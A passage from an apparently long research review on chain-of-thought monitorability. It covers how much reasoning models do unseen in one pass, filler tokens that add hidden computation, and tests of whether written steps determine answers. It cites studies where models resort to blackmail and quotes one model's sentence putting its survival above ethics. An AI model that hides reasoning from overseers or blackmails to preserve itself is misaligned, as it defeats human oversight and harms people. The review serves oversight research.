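Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The researcher puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked facts when some of them are obscure, and Sol's at two or three.

These are small numbers, and a model can sometimes reach the right answer without going through every link. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed an element in that range would be right perhaps one time in six. The 20% in the last row (4 correct out of 20) may be little better than guessing, but guessing can't explain the higher rows.

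A person who knew all the facts could answer even the longest version in a couple of minutes. Astra usually fails that version, yet it solves mathematics problems that take a good student 40 minutes. One likely reason is that the student spends much of that time finding the right approach, trying ones that don't work and doing routine algebra. A model may recognise the right approach at once, and it can do some of the rest in parallel. The steps that have to happen in order may form only a short chain.

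### Extra tokens with nothing in them

There is some direct evidence for parallel work. Wei and colleagues' rows of dots and EleutherAI's blanks had not helped earlier models, but filler does help Astra. The researchers behind the horizon estimate added a string of consecutive numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of each question, and Astra still had to answer without steps. On competition mathematics, where it started at 77.1%, accuracy went up as follows:

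| Numbers added | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 2.1 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Like the dots, the numbers can't carry an intermediate result. But each extra token gives the model another position at which to run all its layers, and later positions can use the results through attention. The model can therefore do more computation in parallel, while its opaque serial depth hardly changes. It might use this to check several cases or try several methods at once, though nobody has examined Astra's internals to find out.

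Filler added at most 3.7 points on graduate-level science questions, and it cut accuracy by up to 14 points on questions about strategic scheming. The researchers describe these as quick tests. Still, the gain on mathematics is large enough to show that an overseer can't work out everything a model can do unseen from limits on depth alone.

### Why Astra needs fewer steps

Memorised problems are the most deflationary explanation. Competition problems circulate widely online, and Astra may have seen some of the test questions, or close relatives, in training. This could inflate the mathematics results. It can't easily account for the questions about airports and elements, because the researcher had just made many of them up. The filler results also count against it, since a model that simply remembered an answer shouldn't need 500 extra tokens to produce it. (They don't settle the matter,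 because extra positions might also help a model retrieve something it half remembers.)

Another candidate is the architecture. Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, recounts the dispute that followed. That dispute prompted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to give his factor-of-two figure for depth.

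Looping could help a model link facts, even though a factor of two sounds small. Suppose an ordinary transformer works out in a late layer which city the question means, but an earlier layer stores the fact about that city's airport. The transformer would have to write a token before it could use that earlier layer again, whereas a looped model runs the layer again and gets a second chance to retrieve the fact. The looped model also carries forward a whole vector, which can hold much more than one word. If this is right, two models of equal depth could differ a good deal in how many facts they can link.

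Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that the loops explain Astra's shorter chains of thought. He thinks the chains are shorter because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable. This is a good argument about the length of chains, but it doesn't explain how Astra answers linked questions without writing a chain at all.

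The explanation with the broadest support is better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes to the architecture both improve reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with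 better reasoning of this kind, and also thinks that architecture can add to the effect.

A plausible reason for the link is that much human writing contains results without the work behind them, such as the total on an invoice or the next move in a chess game. To predict such a token well, a model has to do the work in one pass or find a shortcut. Pretraining therefore rewards one-pass computation directly, whereas later training on reasoning mostly rewards answers that come after a chain of thought.

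But perplexity measures how well a model predicts, not what it has learned to do inside its layers. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so a correlation across models can't separate these influences. It also isn't obvious why a gradual improvement in prediction would take a model from two or three linked facts to four or five in one generation. Most likely, pretraining drives the general trend and looping, if the reports are right, contributed to the jump on linked facts. To test this properly, someone would have to train models with and without loops to the same perplexity and compare their one-pass answers, which outsiders can't do with Astra.

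It matters which explanation is right, because a developer that wants its models to keep depending on written steps could decide against looping but could hardly decide against better pretraining. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the many other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If so, developers will keep reducing the need for written steps as they make better models, whether or not they intend to.

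## Whether the written steps determine the answer

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps can't show whether it bases its answer on the steps it writes. Researchers test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes too, as in the earlier example of altering 378 to 379. They cut the text short, insert an error or delete a step. Some leave the text unchanged and read the likely answer from the model's internal state as it writes.

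### Cutting the text short and inserting errors

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports early versions of these tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, typically writing about four sentences before each answer. The researchers used truncation and corruption, the two tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues also applied to decomposition. For truncation, they cut the text after some sentence and asked the model for its answer. For corruption, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest.

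In one multiple-choice problem, the model's answer clearly depended on its written steps. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose the right option, 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its written steps to 20%, it went on to write 6%, which was not among the options, so it picked 4.67%.

On other questions, the written steps had little effect on the answer. The two middle columns of the table below show the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the steps.

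| Questions | Text cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy gain from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Civil service logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but barely raised accuracy, so they must have made right answers wrong almost as often as they corrected wrong ones. A small accuracy gain therefore doesn't mean that the written steps have no effect on the model's answer.

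Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of the model's written steps and let the model write the rest. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged, which counts against the idea that the model hides information in its choice of words. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always reveal the answer, so any test that leaves those sentences in place will make the earlier ones look unimportant.

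They also found that larger models seemed to rely on their text less. On seven of the eight datasets, writing steps changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance fell as the model got larger and as the sums got easier. But a model that is often wrong without steps has more wrong answers that the steps could change. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with other families of models and found that an adjusted version of the measure tracked accuracy very closely. The measure may therefore be too crude to show much about how a model uses its text.

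### Models follow more errors on harder problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the corruption test on a much larger scale. They started from 7,691 problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. For example, a problem might state that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, while the altered step has her buying 7 and ending up with 12. The model can then do one of three things:

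- ignore the error and write that she has 8 apples
- correct it, by pointing out that the problem gives 3 and not 7
- follow it, and get a wrong final answer from the 12 apples.

Jia and Mu sorted 21,238 continuations this way, using simple rules and another language model as a judge.

| | Accuracy before any change | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
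| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The same pattern appears within MMLU, where every question has four options and the inserted errors are of the same kinds. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it got 93% of the questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it got 36% right. This comparison is the cleanest evidence in the study because the three datasets in the table differ in more than difficulty.

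One of those differences is the type of error. On GSM8K, the researchers altered numbers and arithmetic signs. On the other two datasets, they inserted statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right. They therefore also tested numerical errors on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, where Gemma followed 64.5% of them, about sixteen times the rate on GSM8K. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, the rate rose from about 12% to 78%. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

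The sixteenfold figure is somewhat too high because most of the GSM8K errors were changed signs, such as a plus turned into a minus, and Gemma followed only 2.6% of those. When the researchers changed numbers by the same amount in both sets of problems, Gemma followed 6% to 9% of the errors on GSM8K and 65% to 68% on the harder arithmetic, about seven to eleven times as many. The type of error also matters more than one would infer from the 0.8% figure. On the same hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed only 18.6% of the inserted statements. An error is most likely to change the answer when the problem is hard and the error is in the calculation itself.

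The line between ignoring an error and correcting it depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Under different instructions, the share of continuations without a wrong answer that counted as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. The label "followed" was much more reliable. Two people who independently labelled 500 continuations agreed on it every time, and their labels matched the study's in 96% of cases. Most of the mismatches with the study's labels were in BIG-Bench Hard, where the automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In a small random sample, the human labels put the share of "followed" continuations at 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the study's labels. The order of the datasets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

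"Followed" also covers every wrong final answer, whatever caused it. On a hard problem, even an interruption that contains no error might throw the model off. Jia and Mu checked for this by counting how many of the new words in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. More reappeared when the answer was wrong, as expected if the model was using the error, but outside GSM8K the overlap was tiny either way (on BIG-Bench Hard, 1.7% for wrong answers and 0.8% for right ones). Part of the rise in "followed" answers with difficulty may therefore come from models being easier to derail on hard problems. This matters least for multistep arithmetic, where the same model mostly withstood inserted statements but not altered numbers.

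The third model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning, followed far fewer errors: 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Llama, which is about the same size, followed 62.8% on MMLU. With this DeepSeek model, the rates no longer rose steadily as accuracy fell. Jia and Mu suggest that the model's training taught it to check its work. However, they altered the numbered steps in its reply, which come after long reasoning. If that reasoning was still part of the input, the model could have found the right answer there.

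### Redoing a step or never using it

Jia and Mu call written steps "decorative" on easy problems, where the model usually gets the right answer despite a corrupted step. But a model that ignores a corrupted step might still have used the original one. After the corrupted line about 12 apples, the next forward pass still has the question as input and can add 5 and 3 again.

Two explanations fit the finding that errors in the written steps affect the answer more as problems get harder. On easy problems, the model may never use the text, or it may use the text but be able to redo any step in a single pass. On hard problems, it can't redo a step so easily, so the error carries into the answer. Because both explanations predict the same pattern, the corruption test can't show which is correct.

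Reasoning models often recover from a disrupted chain of thought by redoing the work in writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the chains of nine open models in seven ways, including errors, such as a made-up mathematical fact, and noise, such as a random Wikipedia paragraph. The models nearly always recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably, but errors and noise could make the chain more than three times as long. The extra length suggests that the models used the written text to get back to the right answer, even though no particular step was essential.

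Recovery often began with a phrase like "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the chain without changing its content, the rewording removed many of these phrases and accuracy fell. Rewording had a different result in 2023, probably because the earlier model's four-sentence texts contained little checking for it to remove. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the results on difficulty would lead one to expect near-perfect recovery.

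Another weakness of corruption tests is that the model would never have written the inserted text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters with four reasoning models, three of which have more than 200 billion parameters. In a test scenario where models often resort to blackmail, the researchers inserted sentences that might prevent it, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had effects close to zero. They then had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations that expressed the same kind of thought. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail entirely.

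A model may ignore an inserted error because it looks out of place, even if the model relies on what it writes itself. The sentences may also have differed in content, since a sentence the model writes at a particular point can address the situation more specifically than one taken from another chain. Either way, a test with artificial text can make the written steps look less important than they are.

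Removing a sentence is no simpler, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the content of a sentence $S$ was gone from the rest of the chain, and then compared the outcomes:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{content of } S \text{ absent}) \;\|\; p(A \mid S \text{ present})\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is what the model ends up doing, such as blackmail or accepting the situation, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ (0 means not at all). Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove permanently and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan kept reappearing after they were removed, but removing them permanently changed the outcome much more. The sentence about survival had almost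 no influence on the decision, though an overseer would probably find it the most alarming in the chain.

### Answers that settle before the text ends

Another approach is to look for the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from some layer into token probabilities the same way the model normally converts the vector from its top layer. At the end of each written step, they recorded the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3.

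In one case, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had to find which of five students had the highest average speed. The probability of the right answer, Evelyn, stood at 0.97 after the first step. The model then wrote ten more steps, all of them arithmetically correct, and concluded that it was Evelyn. Throughout those ten steps the probability never moved by more than 0.03. A reader would take the calculations for the way the model found the answer, though by this measure it already had one. (The name Evelyn also has to appear in the calculations, which could raise its probability for a different reason, but that wouldn't easily keep it so high for ten steps.)

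At 61.9% of steps across all models and tasks, the internal signal and the text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer. Li and colleagues call 58% of the disagreements "confabulated" steps, and they interpret most of these as text the model writes after it has already settled on an answer.

That interpretation goes further than the definition. A step counts as confabulated if the signal and the text differ and the probability changes by less than 0.02. The probability can also be flat because it stays low. About 85% of these steps came from runs in which the signal did not reach the answer two or more steps before the text did, so they aren't clear cases of early commitment. Li and colleagues also argue that the steps can't be genuine checks, because in 314 runs the model's preferred answer never changed during such a step. But they selected the steps for their flat probability,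 so a check that uncovered a mistake would not have been in the sample.

The probability of the answer may also track when the model states the answer rather than when it solves the problem. In a problem about the smallest value of an expression, one model wrote an inequality showing that the value was at least 16. The probability of "16" was still zero after that step and jumped to 1 only in the next, where the model stated the answer. If the probability can stay at zero after the model has written the solution, a high probability might not mean that the model has solved the problem.

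The study's edits to the text are better evidence. Replacing confabulated steps with unrelated text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps did. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step gave answers 7.8 points more accurate than cutting it at a random one. Many of these steps therefore seem not to affect the answer, whatever the model computes internally.

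Truncation tests on six reasoning models, including three of the same ones, support the same conclusion without relying on a reading of the internal state. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each chain at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its highest level. The share was 79% on the competition problems of MATH-500 and 57% on the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Answers from the full chain were 9 percentage points less accurate than answers from the best cut, but this exaggerates the loss because the best cut was picked from many noisy measurements.

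These results are about the later part of the chain, and the first third may well be essential. A step may also be useful even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. If a model checks its arithmetic and finds no error, cutting the check makes no difference, but von Recum and colleagues found that models recover from errors through such checks.

### Deleting one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence from a model's written reasoning, then asked the model to answer the question again given the remaining sentences. This test needs no access to a model's internals, so they could include commercial systems. They call the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer "necessity". They compared necessity with the accuracy gained from writing steps, and used the comparison to divide the behaviour of 16 models into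 three modes.

| Mode | Steps raise accuracy by over 20 points | Necessity over 20% | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Yes | Yes | Nemotron-Ultra on GSM8K (43 points, 89%) |
| Scaffolding | Yes | No | Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K (94 points, 1%) |
| Decoration | No | No | GPT-OSS-120B on film reviews (6 points, 0.3%) |

Scaffolding is a useful addition to the usual choice between real and fake reasoning, since a model may need to write something without needing any particular sentence. Necessity was low for most general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 on GSM8K (4.8%) and GPT-5.4 when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative (0.1%). Necessity was about 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on both tasks and over 90% for versions of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for solving problems,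 makes models use their steps.

Low necessity is weak evidence that a model doesn't use its text. When a step is deleted, the model can redo it from the question, and the remaining sentences usually include the conclusion. Necessity can also fall to zero if the text contains just two independent routes to the answer. Suppose a model works out 27 × 14 as 270 + 108 and then again as 280 + 98. Deleting either line leaves 378 in the text, so neither counts as necessary, even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty consider multiple routes but argue that with $k$ of them, necessity can be at most $1/k$, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. But $1/k$ is only an upper limit, so a model with far fewer routes could also have a necessity of 0.1%.

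The high scores have a different problem. Most likely, the models often returned nothing the scoring program could read, and the program counted this as a changed or wrong answer. When o4-mini was given a film review and just one sentence of its own reasoning, its answer matched the original only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on these reviews when it had to answer without steps. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected one such fault in how their program read Claude's answers on news topics, which lowered Claude's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%. The three modes are useful concepts, but the study is poor evidence about which models belong in which.

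### What dependence leaves out

Apart from that study, the blackmail experiments and the tests from 2023, nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Jia and Mu tested no model above 9 billion, and they measured a problem's difficulty by how well each model does on it. A stronger model should therefore start to follow errors only on harder problems. GPT-6 Astra solves 97% of grade-school mathematics problems in one pass, so an overseer who altered a step in one of them would probably learn little about how the model handles problems near its limit.

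Even when changing the text changes the answer, the text may leave out much of the model's computation. If altering the written 378 changes the answer, the model is using that number, but the test doesn't show how it got 378 or whether it would have reached 18 without writing anything. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no separate way to see the model's internal process, and Jia and Mu claim only to measure how the text affects the answer.

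Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The CVs differed only in the name, which suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender. Models in such tests almost never mention race or gender in their reasoning. The researchers restarted the reasoning after each sentence to measure how much that sentence changed the chance of an interview. Calling a candidate overqualified, for instance, lowered it considerably. The name affected which of these sentences the model tended to write, and this helped explain the bias in its decisions. An overseer could confirm that the written reasons influenced the decision by deleting or altering them, but would still not learn that the name had influenced which reasons the model gave.

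## Whether one-pass and stepwise answers agree and share internal machinery

Tests that alter the written steps don't show whether the model would have given the same answer without them. Comparing average accuracy with and without the steps doesn't show this either.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in both modes:

| | Stepwise right | Stepwise wrong | Total |
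|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| One-pass wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

This model's two modes score 90% and 85% on the 100 questions, but on 19 of them one mode is right and the other is wrong. With these accuracies, that number could be anywhere from 5 to 25, and it would be about 22 if the modes' errors were unrelated. The modes therefore agree only slightly more often than two unrelated solvers would. They may also give different wrong answers to the three questions that both get wrong.

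Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, prompted 15 open models to answer MMLU questions directly and, separately, to reason first. The table gives percentages of all questions for five of the models. The last column shows the value expected if the two methods kept their accuracies but made unrelated errors.

| Model | One-pass accuracy | Stepwise accuracy | Only stepwise right | Only one-pass right | Modes differ | If unrelated |
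|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 17.7 | 31.5 | 50 |
| Gemma 9B | 69.3 | 69.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 18.7 | 42 |
| Phi 14B | 78.1 | 84.1 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 31 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 32 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 13.1 | 30 |

Gemma 9B is no more accurate on average when it reasons in steps, but on nearly one question in five, only one of its one-pass and stepwise answers is correct. The two are still both right or both wrong much more often than they would be by chance. This is weak evidence of a shared process, because some questions are easy for everyone, and even two different models would tend to get the same ones right.

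The net gain depends on how many wrong answers the steps correct and how many right answers they spoil. If $A$ is one-pass accuracy, $r_c$ the share of wrong answers that become right and $r_o$ the share of right answers that become wrong, then

$$\text{gain} = r_c(1 - A) - r_o A$$

For LLaMA 70B, working in steps corrects 38.1% of the wrong answers and spoils only 7.2% of the right ones, but the model starts with so many right answers that the two effects almost cancel. The main difference in larger models is that steps spoil fewer right answers. From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 32B, the share of right answers spoiled falls from 32.8% to 6.8%, while the share of wrong answers corrected rises only from 29.9% to 33.9%.

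Yang and colleagues interpret these numbers with a two-stage theory borrowed from psychology, in which the model first retrieves an answer and then adjusts it by reasoning. The counts don't test this theory, because a separate procedure that made its own mistakes would also turn some right answers wrong and some wrong ones right.

Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. METR's repeat runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that a model can correct some of its wrong answers just by trying again. To show that the mode matters, a study has to find more disagreement between one-pass and stepwise answers than between two runs in the same mode.

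Another problem is that turning off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning in writing. Many recent models are hybrids, which let the user turn thinking on or off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared Qwen3-8B in its no-thinking mode with an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode, and found that the hybrid only partly suppressed its reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports the same for other released hybrids, whose no-thinking answers were longer than an ordinary model's and still contained words typical of reflection. Studies that rely on the switch may therefore be comparing more written reasoning with less, rather than with none, which would make one-pass and stepwise answers look more alike than they are.

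### Judgements, values and refusals

Moral questions often have no right answer to score, so researchers can only check whether the model's verdict changes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models 100 scenarios with reasoning off and on. The scenarios included trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, and contemporary dilemmas such as predictive policing. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also had to name the ethical framework behind their judgement, such as utilitarianism or deontology.

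| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Most verdicts stayed the same between modes. Some of the changes are probably noise, because a model's three answers within a single mode also disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, though using the majority answer reduces this. The framework label varied more within a mode, on 4 to 22 scenarios, so its higher rate of change between modes is weak evidence that reasoning alters the grounds for a judgement.

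The results for Claude and Gemini offer limited reassurance. Claude wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, about two sentences, so its stability is little evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini's thinking cannot be turned off completely, so Madur compared minimal thinking with low thinking.

On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, reasoning seemed to bring them closer. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur selected these scenarios because of that disagreement, so one would expect some increase just from asking again. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed (0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

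Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model is riskier still. An earlier study found OpenAI's o1-mini more utilitarian than GPT-4o on the trolley problem, which suggested that reasoning might push models towards utilitarian answers. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that the question "Should I...?" had triggered safety refusals in GPT-4o. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models he tested gave utilitarian answers, with or without reasoning. Reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian on the footbridge dilemma, where saving the group means pushing someone to their death, but he could not separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

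The evidence on refusals consists mostly of totals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to four models that can run with reasoning on or off, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Turning reasoning on changed the refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three requests. A net change of three could mean that only three decisions changed, or that a model newly refused 20 requests and newly answered 17 others. A developer worried about a particular kind of request would need to see the individual decisions.

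Individual decisions may change when a model answers in one pass. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that the choice between refusing and complying varied much less from run to run when they held the reasoning text constant. So the decision depends partly on which chain of thought the model writes, and a one-pass decision can't depend on a written chain of thought in this way.

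Making the same unusual mistake in one pass and in steps is better evidence of shared machinery than answering correctly both ways. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports such a mistake in tests of how models judge the reliability of sources. With reasoning on or off, three Claude models and Qwen3 32B were influenced by whether a source described its methods in a scholarly style, but trusted specious numbers about as much as plausible ones. The paper concludes that the flaw is present before the model starts to reason and that the reasoning doesn't correct it. This is plausible, although training on the same data could also have produced the same flaw in two different procedures.

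Other biases do change with reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models showed less implicit bias when they reasoned first. Testing a model with reasoning on could therefore make its one-pass answers look less biased than they are.

### What happens when people put their thinking into words

Researchers looking for tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy took many of their ideas from psychology. In the 1980s, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that voicing thoughts as they come may slow people down but doesn't change the course of their thinking, whereas explaining those thoughts requires extra thinking and can change its course.

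A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people performed, but that asking them to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance, often for the better.

Putting things into words can also make people perform worse. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were later worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect called verbal overshadowing. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, describing the face lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points if people did it just before the line-up, but only about 4 if they did it earlier. People can also learn the hidden rules behind strings of letters from examples without being able to state those rules,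 but they get worse at judging whether a string fits when they have to explain their judgements.

These findings suggest useful tests for language models, but they don't transfer directly. People who think aloud could have kept thinking without the words. A language model's words feed back into its computation, so writing can change what it does next even if the text only reports what it has already worked out. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) note that both people and models do better on some problems when they work step by step, but that it is unclear whether the reasons are similar.

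### Tasks that written reasoning makes harder

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu and colleagues tested models on six tasks where verbal thinking makes people perform worse. Written reasoning lowered the models' accuracy on three of them: the hidden letter rules, recognising faces and learning categories with exceptions. The largest drop was 36 points on the letter rules, but it compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so part of it may be due to other differences between the models. On the other three tasks, written reasoning did no harm or even helped, so its effect on people is only a rough guide to its effect on models.

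The earlier paper *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found the opposite on trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. It reported that reasoning helped ChatGPT models avoid those answers, though the models also solved most of the questions when told to answer as briefly as possible.

More recent models still lose accuracy on some tasks when thinking is on. The clearest case comes from *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. Answers that the scoring program failed to read did not cause the drop. The model got about 27 questions right only with thinking off for every one it got right only with thinking on. Gemma 9B's gains and losses on MMLU, by contrast, were nearly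 even.

The effect depends on the model. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the same kinds of task. According to *SyntaxBench*, this is because the model can already do these tasks, and the extra text adds variation that causes more mistakes than it corrects. This fits the formula for the gain, since a model that is right 95% of the time has few mistakes to fix.

Results on common-sense questions vary by type. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped when the model had to look past the literal meaning of a remark to its social purpose. It hurt on questions with ambiguous wording or a misleading physical set-up, where the first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led the model away from it.

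*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning is correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of them. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, because hard questions could lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. The models also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one of them. They did better when they had to work out an answer before comparing it with the options.

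*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested whether models could infer a hidden rule from examples and predict the next value. GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 21.4% of the time when its answer was taken directly from its next-token probabilities. After written reasoning it was right 9.0% of the time, barely above the 6.25% expected from guessing. The model seems to have picked up some of the pattern but failed to use it in its reasoning. The GPT-4o test used one prompt and a small sample, and the paper calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

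In these cases, the one-pass answer contains something that the written procedure loses. This is evidence against the idea that stepwise work is the same process with more time. The two modes may still have something in common, because the written reasoning could start from the same information and then go wrong.

### What would count as the same mechanism

The evidence so far covers only the models' answers. Finding a trace of 378 in both runs of the 27 × 14 task would not be enough to show that one-pass and stepwise answering also share internal machinery, because the model might represent the product without using it.

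A stronger test would move the product from one run to the other. The researchers could run the model on 27 × 15 in steps, take the internal vector that represents 405 just before the model adds the digits, and put it into a one-pass run on 27 × 14. If the answer changed from 18 to 9, that would be good evidence that the later layers use the product the same way in both modes. If it stayed at 18, the modes might work differently, or the researchers might have moved the wrong vector.

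The closest evidence comes from experiments on questions that link two facts. Pan and colleagues report that Biran and colleagues (2024) found one-pass answers often fail because the model identifies the linking fact in too late a layer. Copying the result back to an earlier layer and rerunning the remaining layers, much as a written step would allow, corrected some of these failures. So on some questions, the model seems to attempt the same two lookups in one pass as it does in steps, but run out of layers.

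On other questions, the model seems to take a shortcut when it answers in one pass. Pan and colleagues also report that one-pass performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the direct associations between the start of a question and its answer. Much of the apparent two-step reasoning therefore relied on those associations. The same model may use a shared procedure for one-pass and stepwise answers on some questions but not on others.

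### Several routes within a stepwise answer

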